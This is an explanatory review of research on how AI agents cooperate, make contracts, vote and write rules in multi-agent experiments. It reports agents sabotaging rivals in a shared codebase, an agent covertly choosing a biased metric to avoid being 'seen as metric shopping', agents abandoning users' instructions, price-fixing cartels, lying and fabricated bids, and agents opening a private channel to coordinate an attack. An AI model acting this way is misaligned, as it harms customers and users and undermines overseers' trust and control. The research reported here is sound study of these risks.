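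### Why contracts worked and sanctions often did not

Tewolde and colleagues' contracts are enforced automatically, without agents giving up points to enforce them, so a self-interested agent has good reason to sign one and then cooperate. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, agents that join a sanctioning group still face the second-order dilemma of who will give up points to enforce cooperation. A self-interested agent could therefore calculate correctly in both experiments and still cooperate under contracts but free-ride under sanctions.

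*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment from 2025 that fits this explanation. Models acting as employers favoured contracts with enforceable incentives over contracts that relied on trust or bonuses. More deliberation brought their behaviour closer to the predictions of game theory.

Tewolde and colleagues told the agents to maximise their points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them the rules without a goal. The experiment without a goal is therefore better evidence of what models do by default. A model that contributes 19 tokens without a goal might contribute far less when working for an owner who wants profit.

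GPT-4o took part in both experiments. When it played with copies of itself, it nearly always joined the sanctioning group and earned more than any other model. When it played with other models, it cooperated more than they did if there was no device for changing the game, but it was the worst at using contracts and mediators. At least in this model, the tendency to cooperate seems to be separate from the ability to change the game for one's own benefit.

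The difference between reasoning models and others had also shrunk by the later experiment. Without a device, Gemini and Qwen defected consistently even in versions without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all their models on text that earlier reasoning models produced. Nobody can tell from these two experiments how much each difference matters, because the device, the instructions, the partners and most of the models all changed between them.

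### Contracts without automatic enforcement

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested promises and contracts in a board game. Two players use up coloured chips to cross a grid, and each starts with chips mostly of one colour. A player earns 20 points for reaching the far corner and 5 for each chip left over. In one version, a player could promise to provide chips for some of the other's later moves and then break the promise.

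The players could also negotiate a contract before moving. One type of contract was converted into code that transferred the chips automatically. In another, a separate language model read the negotiations and determined whether the agreement covered each move. A third let players share the points they earned for finishing, so a player who needed help could reward a player who didn't need any. The six models had done poorly on boards where only one player depended on the other, and contracts could improve on their results from ordinary trading.

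Enforcement matters a great deal when agents make contracts with each other. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), one agent negotiated a catering contract with another, and both were then left to carry it out over several weeks of changing prices, spoiled food and lost deliveries. Nothing forced them to keep their word. Depending on the setting, agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 per cent of episodes, often to make extra profit. They still broke contracts that had been made easier to keep.

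Telling the agents not to defect, or describing institutional incentives against it, reduced the defection rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, though the agents earned less. In standard theory, an unenforced promise does not change the game, and these agents behaved much as that theory predicts until the experimenters changed their instructions or incentives.

The agents also had trouble writing contracts when conditions were uncertain. When conditions were predictable, they usually found terms that both sides could meet and benefit from. In one highly uncertain environment, only three of nine pairings of models did so, and a simple bargaining program did better. Agents seldom added clauses for unexpected events unless the experimenters prompted them to. The prisoner's dilemma does not reveal this difficulty, because a contract in that game needs to cover only four outcomes.

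### Electing a leader

Agents who share a resource can also elect a leader. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had eight agents share a resource that regrew after each harvest. In the version with elections, four of the agents were candidates, whose prompts gave them different attitudes, from altruistic to competitive. Each candidate proposed a policy, and the one with the most votes led the group for one round. The policy was only advice, since each agent still decided in private how much to take.

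Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elections harvested 55 per cent more in total than groups without leaders and lasted 129 per cent longer. The elections may explain only part of this difference, because half the members of a typical elected group were candidates, and those with altruistic prompts took little for themselves. Groups without leaders had no such members.

Groups with elections also harvested 17 per cent more than groups with a fixed leader, averaged over all the types of leader. But with GPT-4o and instructions to be truthful, groups with a fixed leader who cared about the group harvested an average total of 221, compared with 179 for groups with elections, and their harvest was more equal. Groups with a fixed competitive leader harvested only 101. Voting may therefore help mainly by protecting a group from a bad leader. The agents usually voted for candidates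 who favoured the group and often gave competitive ones no votes.

### Writing and passing laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents much more freedom to invent rules. Five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed 7 units of fish per round to survive. After every harvest, they could talk and write laws as short computer programs. A law could limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or remove an agent from the group. Software tested each proposal and showed the voters its immediate effects. Laws passed by a majority applied automatically in later rounds.

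Rehm tested eight models, with five runs of each in every condition. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that finished without anyone starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75 per cent with them. The increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In a harsher version, the lake's sustainable yield fell to 28 units while five agents needed 35. In that version, only 2.5 per cent of groups with laws avoided starvation, and none without laws did.

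The agents readily came up with rules, making 2,171 proposals in the main experiment and passing 531. Catch limits passed 35 per cent of the time, but proposals whose preview named an agent to be removed passed only 1.6 per cent of the time. A yield of 28 can feed four agents, so a group could have survived by removing one agent while the lake was full. Yet in the harsh version, 91 of the 118 proposals that named agents to remove would have expelled two or more at once, and only one of those 91 passed.

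This obstacle differs from the one Tewolde and colleagues' agents faced. A good contract in the prisoner's dilemma can benefit everyone who signs it, whereas a law that expels someone clearly harms a member who can vote on it. In the harsh version, giving the agents a shared treasury of 100 units raised the share of runs in which the group survived without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. The agents still had to pass a law to share out the money, but they kept all five members in ten of the eleven successful runs. Extended reasoning also raised the share to 27.5 per cent, here because the agents proposed and passed more removals. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised it only to 15 per cent.

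The vote also depended heavily on how the law was presented. Rehm tested one law that removed an agent, varying when the removal would happen. Voters approved it on 8 per cent of ballots when the preview named an agent who would leave at once, and on 55 per cent when the removal would come later and the preview showed nobody leaving. Most voters understood the delayed version, since two-thirds of them mentioned the removal in their reasons.

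A single sentence in the prompt could matter even more. Under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal on 34 per cent of ballots when the prompt had no added sentence. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, while adding one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The same model might therefore adopt a rule in one system and reject it in another because their developers worded the instructions differently.

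## AI agents that make their own arrangements in open-ended settings

The agents in Rehm's fishery wrote their own laws, but software gave them a procedure for proposing laws, counted the votes and enforced the result. Agents that share a codebase or a market often have no such procedure. Researchers have recently observed some agents that had no way to make an arrangement and others that had a way but never used it. They have also observed agents making bad arrangements, and arrangements that were good for the agents but bad for somebody else.

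### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a program, each in a different programming language. All three had to work on the same copy of the program, so at most one could succeed, and at first none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time. The agents could leave messages in the shared files, but they had no voting procedure, referee or ready-made contract.

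With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They locked one another out, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own. Some runs ended by force, when one agent shut out the rest. In others, all but one agent gave up, all three accepted a truce, or the conflict was never settled. Most runs with the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

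The agents that made peace often worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They removed their sabotage, left apologies in the files and asked a human to decide. The older models could have done the same, since they could write to the same files. Anthropic thinks the older models kept fighting because they did not consider what the other agents were trying to achieve.

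The 98 per cent figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of those runs one agent won by force and only then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. The more capable models could also take forceful action sooner. The three agents were always copies of one model, so the result is weak evidence about whether agents from rival companies would reach an agreement.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents invented a contest that nobody had suggested to them. They measured how well the program performed in each language, and the losers let the winner's version stand. In one run, the agent working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

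A biased contest can be better for everyone than a fight. Suppose each of the three agents values getting its own language at 3 and loses 1 in an endless fight. A fair contest is then worth 1 to each agent. If the measures give the Rust agent an 80 per cent chance of winning and its two rivals 10 per cent each, the contest is worth 2.4 to the Rust agent and 0.3 to each rival. The rivals would prefer a fair contest, but they would rather have 0.3 than lose 1. Knight's herders accepted a lopsided grazing rule for the same reason.

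The losing agents also gave up their users' instructions. Somebody had to lose, and standing down was certainly better than sabotage. But the users had not agreed to a contest, and some might have wanted their agent to stop and ask. The contest solved the problem if the agents are the players, but if the users are the players, two of the three lost a contest they didn't know about.

### Talking without cooperating

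Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures for this game but presents the result as an example of a wider tendency for copies of a model to make the same choices. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of their code the same name.

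Being alike could have helped the Claude agents cooperate. Tennenholtz's identical programs cooperate because each reads the other's code before it acts. But the Claude agents could only exchange promises, and if one found a reason to break its promise, the others probably found the same reason.

Sometimes the agents had no way to reach an agreement. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity, which made that capacity a common-pool resource. When they could not coordinate, they wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Hardin's model of a shared pasture describes these agents well. Anthropic suggests that a forum for agreeing on good practice might help, depending on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

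Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game, with a forum available to them. Agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes, then abandoned them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because they had divided the shared project without being told to, and each kept to its own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 worked heavily on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. None of these ways of dividing the work produced a good game.

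### Cooperation at the customers' expense

Agents cooperated much more readily when they were selling goods. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where each could buy stock at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public price list.

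The sellers in such a market face a social dilemma. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per item, 120 customers would buy at a price of 10, and each price increase of 1 drives away ten customers. If competition pushes the price down to 10, the sellers make no profit. If they all charge 13, they sell 90 items in total and make a profit of 90 each. But if only one seller cut the price to 12, that seller could take all 100 customers willing to pay that much and make 200. Each seller is therefore tempted to undercut the others, though all three do better if nobody does.

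But the sellers' joint profit of 270 comes entirely from the 90 customers, who each pay 3 more than under competition. Another 30 customers go without an item that was worth more to them than it cost to supply. If those items were worth an average of 1.5 above cost, customers lose another 45 that nobody gains. A table that lists only the sellers' payoffs would show the price agreement as a success. Ostrom similarly worried that fishers who agree to limit their catch might be running a cartel.

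The sellers did not need to change the rules to do this. They met repeatedly and could see one another's prices, so each could expect rivals to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. By the folk theorem, high prices can be an equilibrium under these conditions if the sellers are patient enough. A single-round model would have wrongly predicted a price close to 10 because it leaves out the later rounds.

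Patience seems to affect whether agents raise or lower prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that patient agents raised prices by 22 per cent when they used DeepSeek-R1 and by 57 per cent when they used a newer closed-source model. Short-sighted agents lowered prices, by 29 per cent with the closed-source model.

The wording of agents' instructions also affects the prices they set. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment that compared two prompts, neither of which told the agents to collude. One emphasised long-run profit, and the other pointed out that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the long-run profit prompt led to much higher ones, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge. Agents given that prompt already had the information that lower prices could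 increase sales, so the reminder in the other prompt seems to have drawn attention to this information rather than added it.

Language models may be more prone to price collusion than older pricing software. When customers all buy from the cheapest seller, standard learning algorithms typically end up at the competitive price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that language-model agents could keep prices high even under this condition. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes auctions in which three buyers and three sellers could send messages over eight rounds. Every model tested used the messages to agree on minimum prices.

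Such agreements can also collapse. The testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), the agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Customers benefit when a cartel collapses like this, so an agent that breaks an agreement does not always cause harm.

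Training can make agents more or less inclined to collude. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, recounts that Claude lied and formed illegal cartels in a competitive version of the vending test. Anthropic blamed training meant to prepare Claude for business and for dealing with hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the later Opus 5 was again breaking truces and inventing supplier bids in the Andon Labs test.

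Keeping agents apart, as the prosecutor does with the two suspects, may not prevent collusion. Anderson describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working independently created their own communication channel and used it to coordinate an attack on another company.

### Towns with a constitution

In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ten agents lived in a simulated town for up to 15 days. They had to spend credits to restore their energy, and they died if it ran out. Any agent at the town hall could propose a change, which took effect if 70 per cent of the votes were in favour. The residents could amend the constitution, share out resources, punish or remove a resident, or create new tools. The initial constitution banned theft, violence and deception, but the residents had to arrange any enforcement themselves.

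Akkil and colleagues ran five versions of the town that differed only in the models behind the agents. The Grok crime count comes from Fortune (2026).

| Model | Articles added to the constitution | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | None | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | Rose throughout | 10 |
| Mixture of all four | 15 | 237 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 in four days | 0 |
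| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | 0 |

The GPT-5-mini agents had the same town hall as the agents in the other towns, and some of their proposals reached a vote, but nobody voted. The Grok agents voted on a few proposals but added nothing to the constitution before they all died. An analyst who knew only what the residents were able to do would have made the same forecast for all five towns.

The Claude agents made 58 proposals and cast 332 votes, 98 per cent of them in favour, although they had been instructed not to vote for everything. Their new articles included a tax on inaction and standards for testable claims. But their town also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when records showed it had some. Laws against violence did not protect generous residents from this.

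The laws may not explain why the Claude agents survived, because all ten Gemini agents survived too, despite constant crime and far fewer new articles. Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether residents obeyed the articles they passed, and they report one representative run for each town. Most of the models were also cheaper versions, so the table is a poor guide to what each company's best model would do.

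Some of the arrangements never took effect. In the mixed town, residents passed a proposal to create a new agent, which was recorded as implemented at the town hall. The survivors spent several days preparing a welcome, but the new agent never appeared. Residents also tried to buy votes. The Grok agents alone made about 25 offers, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two trades across all five towns, and in one the recipient returned the money. Unlike Jackson and Wilkie's players, these agents could not make binding promises of payment.

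The same model could behave very differently depending on which models it lived with. Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. The mixed town had just three Grok agents and one reported run, so their assigned roles could explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that how an agent behaves among copies of itself may not predict how it will treat others.

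Agents can also overuse their ability to make rules. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes an experiment in which the political scientist Andy Hall asked agents to write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than policy. They continued to do so after warning one another about getting bogged down in process.

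Kozobarich followed the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies share a group chat and work towards common goals. In one game, any agent might secretly be a saboteur whose task was to hide a reference to an egg in the group's code. One agent wrongly decided that the untidy spacing in GPT-5's code spelled out a hidden message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out. They voted out another agent after a technical failure, and let the decision stand even after a human administrator explained what had happened. The agents had a working way to sanction one another and were willing to use it, but both times they used it on an innocent agent.

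### A host that cheats

The agents in a rebuilt version of Emergence World made the opposite mistake. Hyland-Wood and colleagues recreated the town from its published prompts and logs because the original code was not public. They called it CoordX World and filled it with Grok agents, since Grok's town had been the most violent in the original.

One of their experiments divided ten agents among three organisations. One organisation hosted the town and was responsible for blocking crimes, keeping the only log and judging complaints. When the host was honest, there were no crimes. In other runs, the researchers programmed the host to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports against the other organisations. Over five runs of two simulated days each, the host let through 71 crimes, rejected all 42 genuine complaints and upheld all 55 false ones. Hurwicz had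 asked who would guard the guardians, and in this town only the residents could have done so.

The two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and they attempted no more crimes against the host's agents than they did under an honest host. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had expected the mistreated agents to stop complaining or to strike back. Nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents, although the rules allowed it. A single agent had committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against members of its own organisation, so residents on every side had a reason to want it removed.

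The agents also had a reason to trust the host, because their instructions in every version said that the system refused crimes and proved reports from the record. This was false when the host cheated, but the agents had only two days to discover that and organise a vote. These Grok agents did not act against a dishonest host, but the experiment can't show that they never would.

Inconvenience can also stop agents from using a power they have. In an earlier experiment in CoordX World, agents could report a crime only by going to the police station. They reported 16 per cent of crimes in one version and 4 per cent in another. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues let them report from anywhere, both figures rose to about a third.

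Agents have to notice that a host is dishonest before they can act against it. Anthropic tested a related skill by having an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could have caught the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. Anthropic concluded that all its models understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but were not disposed to act on this unless prompted.

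Hyland-Wood and colleagues' remedy is a shared record. Each organisation keeps a copy and checks every action for itself, and an action takes effect only if the other organisations accept it, so the remedy does not depend on the agents noticing anything. With this system, the same attempts at cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in five runs. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the record, and all three designed the rules it uses to check actions. They registered their plans in advance and published their data, which limits the scope for selective reporting. But the agents had no means of attacking the protocol itself, so its success in these runs was largely a result of its design.

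## What the debate implies for testing and designing systems of AI agents

Most tests of cooperation among AI agents use a game with fixed rules. Every model can then face the same game, and theorists know what a self-interested player should do in it. But if Ostrom's objection also applies to AI agents, these tests leave out the agents' ability to change the rules, which could affect the result. Researchers disagree about whether to keep running fixed games, and designers have to decide how much power over the rules to give their agents.

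### What a fixed game can establish

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. They asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. They could then use the answers to calculate how a model's strategy would do against opponents it had never played.

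Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated unless the other player had just exploited it. Against this strategy, a player who always defects gets 5, then 1, then 5 again, because Claude goes back to cooperating after each round of mutual defection. That averages 3, the same as cooperating, but the 5 comes first, so defecting gets more if the game might end. When each round has a 50 per cent chance of being the last, always defecting gets about 7.3 in total and cooperating gets 6. Claude kept the same strategy even then. When Pal and colleagues announced that a match would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Pal and colleagues suggest using the method as a standard way to track new models, and it suits that purpose well.

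A fixed game can also serve as a worst case, since it shows what agents do without contracts, mediators or votes. Some real systems lack these too, including the one that Anthropic's agents flooded with requests. But success in the fixed game doesn't guarantee success when these mechanisms are added. GPT-4o, for example, had trouble with contracts and mediators in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues. And when agents sell to the public, the fixed game is the best case for customers, because the agents can't make arrangements with each other.

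### The case against another prisoner's dilemma

Cecilia Elena Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (2025) that more experiments of this kind would reveal little about advanced agents. She says that simple games are too unlike real situations, while complicated ones make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Models also react to wording unrelated to the incentives, and their training data probably included discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that is bad at pursuing goals may cooperate out of incompetence, which could falsely reassure its developers. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

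Pal and colleagues' results support her point about wording. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", three of the five models switched to defecting almost always, although the payoffs were the same. Her point about incompetence now looks weaker, because it relies on research from 2024, and most of Tewolde and colleagues' agents defected consistently without a device and wrote contracts that worked.

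Tilli proposes studying the properties of agents one at a time. Researchers would measure how far an agent has a property and, separately, how that property affects groups. Her list includes keeping commitments even when this leaves the agent worse off, looking for changes that would benefit everyone, identifying institutions that do not yet exist, and proposing or supporting their creation. A fixed prisoner's dilemma can't measure the abilities that involve new institutions, because an agent with a good idea for a contract can still only cooperate or defect.

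Tilli does not claim that all these properties are desirable, and an agent that is good at founding institutions might form a cartel. She also concedes that simulations can test whether agents with known properties behave as predicted. A later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), adds properties that appear only when agents interact. The ability to make rules is partly such a property, because a proposal usually has no effect until other agents accept it.

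Simple games remain useful for finding out why agents cooperate. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) suggests changing one condition at a time. If an agent helps its copies because they share its goals, it should stop when their interests conflict, whereas an agent that values the group for its own sake should keep helping. If the agent's choice is hidden from its partner, the partner can't reciprocate, so an agent that still helps must have another motive.

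Even simple tests can go wrong. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its own first release, in which software had recorded default answers as if the models had chosen them. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends checking whether a result holds after small changes to the agent's persona, the wording of the game and the format of its history.

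### Changing the rules instead of the model

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) compared the effect of the rules with that of the model. Four buyers valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could each supply one at a cost of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best three trades produce a total gain of 120. Chupilkin kept these numbers fixed and tested five ways of trading. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that the agents achieved.

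| How they traded | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids, matched by computer | 92 | 98 | 64 | 100 | 89 |
| Traders arrive in turn and post or accept offers | 80 | 89 | 81 | 35 | 72 |
| Sellers post prices | 68 | 75 | 55 | 68 | 67 |
| Buyers post prices | 68 | 86 | 51 | 60 | 66 |
| Random pairs each make one proposal | 54 | 57 | 33 | 81 | 56 |

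Changing the rules made a difference of up to 32 percentage points, averaged over the models, compared with up to 24 for changing the model, averaged over the rules. Gemini ranked first when agents traded in random pairs and last when they arrived in turn, so a benchmark that used only one of these rules would give a misleading ranking.

The experiment was small, with ten markets for each combination, and the agents could not choose the rules. If they could have, they might not have chosen the most efficient one. When sellers posted prices, buyers received 84 per cent of the gains realized, or roughly 56 per cent of the 120 available. With sealed bids, sellers received more than half of the gains realized, which left buyers less than 45 per cent of the 120. Buyers would prefer posted prices, even though that rule wasted a third of the possible gain. Knight's herders faced a similar conflict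 over grazing rights.

### Testing the ability to change rules

A test of agents' ability to change the rules could use four versions of the same situation. In the first, the rules are fixed. In the second, the researchers impose a rule that they know works. In the third, they tell the agents that they can write and adopt their own rules. In the fourth, the agents have the same powers, but the researchers don't mention them. If groups scored 20, 90, 70 and 25, in that order, this would suggest that the agents are good at making rules when invited to but rarely notice that they can.

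The researchers would also need to record each step between an idea and its effect. Rehm's fishery is a good model because it separates proposing a law, getting it to run as code, passing it and surviving under it. Letting one agent pass laws alone did little to prevent starvation, but that agent passed only 3.3 laws per run, compared with 10.6 for groups that voted and used extended reasoning. Its poor result may therefore reflect how few laws it passed, which a test that recorded only survival would not have shown.

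Tests should have agents vote on rules that would harm them as well as rules that would harm others. In Rehm's experiment, agents using one Qwen model approved their own proposals 85 per cent of the time when the preview showed that another agent would have to leave, but only 3 per cent of the time when it showed that the proposer would. Timing matters too. All seven groups that removed their first member within the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until about halfway or later. There were few groups, however, and the healthier ones may simply have acted sooner.

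After a group adopts a rule, the test should give its members a reason to break it. The test should also count the effects on outsiders and include cases in which agents should leave the rules unchanged, because otherwise sellers who agree on minimum prices would get a perfect score.

### How AI agents differ from people

Evidence about people is a poor guide to some of these design questions, because few human institutions have members who can copy themselves. Suppose a town of ten agents needs 70 per cent of the vote to pass a law, and three agents favour it. If copies can vote, the three need only 14 copies in total to pass the law by 17 votes to 7. Ostrom's first design principle calls for clear boundaries around the users of a resource, which are hard to maintain if users can quickly copy themselves.

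*Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) shows that even the number of agents depends partly on the rules. In its simulation, 16 agents had their route-planning skill copied, and the originals and copies carried out 64 tasks. Under one set of rules, each copy became an independent supplier. Under another, the original's owner licensed the copy and collected the payment. Under a third, the copy became a successor that shared some of the original's duties. The work was identical in all three runs, but the economy had 24 participants under licensing and 40 under the other two arrangements, including eight customers in each case.

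Reputation is also a weaker restraint on an agent that can change its name. If a player in the suspects' repeated game can give up 0.2 to return under a new name that others trust, it escapes retaliation and keeps 0.8 of the 1 it gains each time it defects. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) concludes that reputation alone may fail when new identities are this easy to get. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that agents might also falsify their records. Perrault and Wilder add that an agent may not care about the reputation of its continuations. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes a kind of company that would hold property for AI agents, so that the law would have something lasting to reward or punish.

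Other differences could make rule changes easier. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, and each checks the other's last step before taking the next. Countries find this difficult with warheads, but programs could do it by adding lines of code that rule out certain actions. Disarmament doesn't work in every game, because a player may gain by stopping halfway. Reading a language model's code reveals little about what the model will decide, so agents may find it easier to trust a contract written in code than to trust each other.

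### Who should make the rules

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that good training is not enough and that agents also need shared systems outside themselves. An ID could link an agent to a person or company, which would make it harder to win votes by using copies of an agent or to escape a bad reputation. Escrow services could enforce agreements between agents, and other systems could reverse some of a hijacked agent's transactions.

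Such systems can fail too. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than websites without one. Bad infrastructure can also be hard to replace. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide, because the system for routing internet traffic did not check the provider's claims. Adoption of a safer version of that system has been slow. Even a reliable system for enforcing agreements does not settle who decides what the agreements contain.

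The argument for letting agents set their own rules resembles Ostrom's argument about the fishers at Alanya, who knew the water better than any official. Agents can draft terms for each new situation, and the contracts they wrote in Tewolde and colleagues' study did well. But Anthropic's agents also used their freedom to fix prices, and some ended conflicts by giving up what their users had asked for.

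Users may not notice when their agents accept bad terms. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents bought and sold real goods for 69 employees and closed 186 deals in a week. People with weaker models got worse results and did not realise it. A rule requiring users' consent would not protect them if they can't tell a good deal from a bad one.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a division of power in which agents write and pass laws as public code, software carries them out, and humans judge disputes. People could inspect the laws without interpreting the agents' reasoning. But Rehm notes that the proposal has no completed evaluation, and readable code can still contain a one-sided deal.

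The choice is simplest when one organisation controls every agent, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls singular governance. That organisation can set the rules and change them when they work badly. When agents serve different owners, the platform that hosts them may have its own interests. *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that a platform could ban users' agents to protect itself from a new kind of intermediary. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that users should normally be free to send agents, that those agents must disclose whom they act for, and that platforms should have to justify restrictions by pointing to likely harm. The dishonest host in CoordX World is a good reason not to let a platform keep the only record and judge complaints against itself.

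Neither users nor platforms can be relied on to protect outsiders, so the law has to set some limits. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) suggests drawing on contract, tort and financial law, which already govern much of what agents do. Enforcement will also matter. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes an experiment by Syrnikov and colleagues in which only strict enforcement curbed collusion between language-model agents.

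Agents can safely have more freedom to change some rules than others. If they share a computing system, they could set their own schedule for using it, as irrigators do with water. Their owners should decide which agents get a vote, since agents could otherwise gain extra votes by copying themselves. Competition law should still stop agents from using their discussions about scheduling to fix prices.
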